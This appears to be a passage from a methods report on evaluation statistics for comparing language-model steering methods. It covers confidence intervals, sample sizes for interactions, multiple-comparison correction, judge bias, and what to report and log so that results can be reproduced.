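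The team can account for this by resampling whole concepts. It draws 40 concepts at random with replacement, keeps all ten prompts for each with their scores under both methods and both settings, and recalculates the interaction. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. With a single concept, the team would resample the prompts instead. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors that also accounts for this, without resampling. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, his clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

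Repeated answers to one prompt should also be grouped in the analysis. *UniSteer* tests each character trait with 20 questions and ten answers per question. If the correlation within a question were 0.5, those 200 answers would provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) had this problem with 13 repetitions of 36 tasks. The variance factor reached 12.4 in the worst case, so the planned sample-size calculation no longer applied, and only adding more tasks would have helped.

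None of these intervals includes the random variation from building the steering vector or training the LoRA matrices. To measure it, the team would have to repeat both steps with different examples or seeds, at least under the main setting.

### How many answers are enough

If two groups each have 400 independent answers whose scores have standard deviation σ, the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of σ√(1/400 + 1/400) = 0.071σ. The difference must exceed 1.96 × 0.071σ, or about 0.14σ, to be significant at the 5% level. With σ = 0.7, that is 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 2.

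A true difference of 0.14σ would reach significance only about half the time. Detecting a difference in 80% of experiments requires a multiplier of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 instead of 1.96.

| Comparison, 400 answers per method and setting | Smallest significant result | True effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods, different prompts | 0.14σ | 0.20σ |
| Two methods, same prompts | 0.10σ | 0.14σ |
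| Interaction, different prompts | 0.20σ | 0.28σ |
| Interaction, same prompts | 0.14σ | 0.20σ |

The rows for the same prompts assume that the two methods' scores correlate at 0.5 across prompts. Using the same prompts helps because a prompt that is hard for one method is often hard for the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variation. Detecting an interaction takes twice as many prompts as detecting a difference of the same size between two methods, because an interaction combines four averages instead of two.

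Miller's sample-size formula covers two models. Extended to the interaction, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + 4v/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of prompts, δ the interaction to detect, K the number of answers per prompt from each method under each setting, v the variance of the score between repeated answers to one prompt, and ω² the variance of the true interaction between prompts. In the worked example, K is 1 and the bracket equals 1.1² = 1.21, so detecting an interaction of 0.20 takes 237 prompts and detecting one of 0.10 takes 949. If prompts that share a concept have ρ = 0.1, detecting them takes about 450 and 1,800 prompts, so the proposed 400 would detect an interaction of 0.20 slightly less than 80% of the time.

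For a fixed total number of answers, it is best to ask each prompt once. Compared with one answer to each of 400 prompts, two answers to each of 200 halve v/K but also halve n, so the part of the error that comes from ω² doubles. Extra answers per prompt are useful when the team has run out of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, pairing scores by task lowers the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 points to 8, and that also averaging many answers per task lowers it to between 2 and 4.

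Greedy decoding doesn't eliminate the noise. Miller imagines true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A single sampled answer has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling. Under greedy decoding, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, so the variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from the questions and repeated answers can't reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern on a code-reasoning test, where the total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8 but came mostly from the questions at 0.2 and mostly from sampling at 0.8.

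### Fifteen interactions

Three pairs of methods and five changes of setting give fifteen interactions to test. If none were real and the tests were independent, the team would still have a 54% chance of finding at least one significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the worked example with ρ = 0.1, the interaction's p-value of about 0.008 would be significant in a single test but would fail Holm's first step, where the threshold is about 0.0033.

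The team should therefore name one interaction in advance, such as steering against prompting with the penalty, and apply the correction to the other fourteen. Adding prompts would also work but would take more resources. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that correcting for many tests increases the number of prompts needed, and a threshold of 0.05/15 would require 82% more.

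The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's correction to every pairwise comparison, so users can't correct only for the comparisons they report. It also calculates clustered standard errors and sample sizes. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to the scores of all the language models at once, with random effects for questions or groups of questions. With added terms for the decoding setting and its interaction with the method, this statistical model would suit the design here.

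### The judge

The team should choose the judge carefully, because that choice probably matters more than the judge's temperature. On the two benchmarks in *CyclicJudge* (2026), a judge's general tendency to mark high or low contributed roughly a hundred times as much variance as the randomness of a single call.

If a judge marks every steered answer 0.1 too low, the gap between the methods is wrong under both settings, but the error cancels in the interaction, which is the difference between the two gaps. A bias toward long answers may not cancel if the settings have different output limits. A second judge can check for such biases on a sample. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) had independent judges regrade 100 answers, and they agreed with the original grades in 89% to 94% of cases.

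### A filled-in report

A reader should be able to rerun the comparison from the paper and its files. The entries below are invented examples. They describe the steered and prompted models under the main setting unless another setting is listed.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, commit 4f2a91c, 16-bit weights |
| Software and hardware | transformers 4.57.1, PyTorch 2.9.0, one H100 |
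| Text sent to the prompted model | start marker; system turn: "You are a helpful assistant. Mention lighthouses in every answer."; user turn: "How do I keep bread fresh?"; marker that opens the assistant's turn; template's date line removed |
| Steering | layer 15, added to every token, including the system prompt |
| Decoding | temperature 1, top-p 1, top-k off, repetition penalty 1.0; all set explicitly, overriding the model's configuration file |
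| Penalty in the "mild penalty" setting | repetition penalty 1.1 on raw logits; counts generated tokens only |
| Output limit | 512 tokens; cut off 31% of steered and 12% of prompted answers |
| Seeds and samples | seed 1 for all methods; one answer per prompt |
| Judge | GPT-5.4, temperature 1, limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning off; full instructions in the repository |
| Tuning budget | 8 strengths and 8 prompts, each on 200 answers per setting; chosen strength 0.4 under the main setting and 0.5 with the penalty |
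| Raw outputs | all 33,600 answers with their marks, including those from tuning |

Reporting the decoding settings takes only a few lines. *SyntaxBench*, for example, lists temperature 0, top-p 1, token limits of 2,048 without reasoning and 8,192 with it, a repetition penalty of 1.0, and no stop sequences.

Other papers are less specific. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* left the temperature at each provider's default and lists this as a limitation. One of its models, Kimi K2.6, rejects requests with temperature 0, so it couldn't be run greedily through that service. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), the logs for the main runs show "null" for temperature and output limit because the software left both out. The researchers didn't verify which defaults the providers applied.

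Raw outputs are worth publishing even when the seed is reported, because the seed may not be enough to reproduce them. The GPT-5.4 service used in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* accepted seeds, but its output wasn't reproducible token by token. Raw outputs can also reveal errors that aren't visible in the scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared individual answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the Pythia model's official answers were empty and had scored zero, whereas the rerun produced text and scored slightly higher.

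If a paper reports perplexity, it should also say whether the calculation averages over tokens or words. Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word for the same model on the same text.

### A toolkit for running the methods

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit from IBM that can run all three methods on the same task. The toolkit divides interventions into changes to the prompt, the weights, the activations and the decoding process, and lets users combine them. Users can run a benchmark with fixed parameters or over a range of values, and can generate several answers per prompt.

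In their example, Miehling and colleagues steer Qwen2.5-1.5B by increasing its attention to the instructions in the prompt. They try six strengths from 5 to 30, with ten trials each. Strengths of about 10 to 15 work best. Above that, the model follows fewer instructions and its answers get worse.

This covers the sweep over strengths, but the sweep applies only to the intervention's parameters. Temperature and output limit are set in the ordinary generation call, so the team would have to write its own loop over the six settings. It would also have to choose the best strength itself, on separate prompts, because tools for selecting parameters are still only planned. The toolkit runs on Hugging Face's library, which Miehling and colleagues say is much slower than vLLM. This is an inconvenience for 34,000 short answers, but it would matter more for a much larger study.

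### Logs and shared formats

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) evaluation software, logs every run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the generation settings, each input and output, the scores and the token counts. By default, it keeps the raw requests to the model only for the first few calls and for errors, and keeping all of them requires turning on an option. If someone changes a setting during a run, a function described in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* returns the final settings. Settings without their own field can go into extra_body, a general field that appears in UK AISI's *inspect_ai*.

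Every Eval Ever is a shared format for results from different sources, with automatic conversion from Inspect's logs. It has fields for generation settings and the judge, and an optional second file for individual answers. Most fields are optional so that it can include old results, and many remain empty. On average across the collection's 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, 23% the output limit and 27% the platform that ran the model.

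| Item | AI Steerability 360 | Inspect log | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | name, in the team's script | name | name |
| Software version | if the team records it | yes | evaluation software; engine if known |
| Text after templating | if the team records it | messages and some raw requests | prompts, in the optional file |
| Decoding settings | in the script | those the team set | those the source reported |
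| Penalty type and scope | in the script | value, but not scope | value, but not scope |
| Output limit and share cut off | limit, in the script | both | both, with the optional file |
| Seeds | in the script | if set | as an extra detail |
| Samples per prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge and its settings | in the script | model and instructions, for some scorers | model and instructions, if known |
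| Tuning budget | range of each sweep | only by counting the logs | as an extra detail |
| Raw outputs | if the team saves them | yes | in the optional file |

The gaps are mostly the items that distinguish one intervention method from another. A log of the messages doesn't show what the chat template added on the server, and the values of any settings left unspecified are missing if only the chosen ones are logged. The tuning budget is also easy to lose, because a team may publish the log of the final run and delete the logs from the search. The simplest solution is to publish the Inspect logs or their equivalent for every run, together with the filled-in table.

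Conference checklists call for less detail. In the checklist included with *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), researchers can make results reproducible by providing code, detailed instructions, a hosted model or a checkpoint. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* answers "yes" and points to an appendix with its prompts, temperatures, sample counts, token limits and grading rules, but another paper could give the same answer with much vaguer instructions. The item on error bars, which appears in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), is more precise. Researchers are asked to state which sources of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors.
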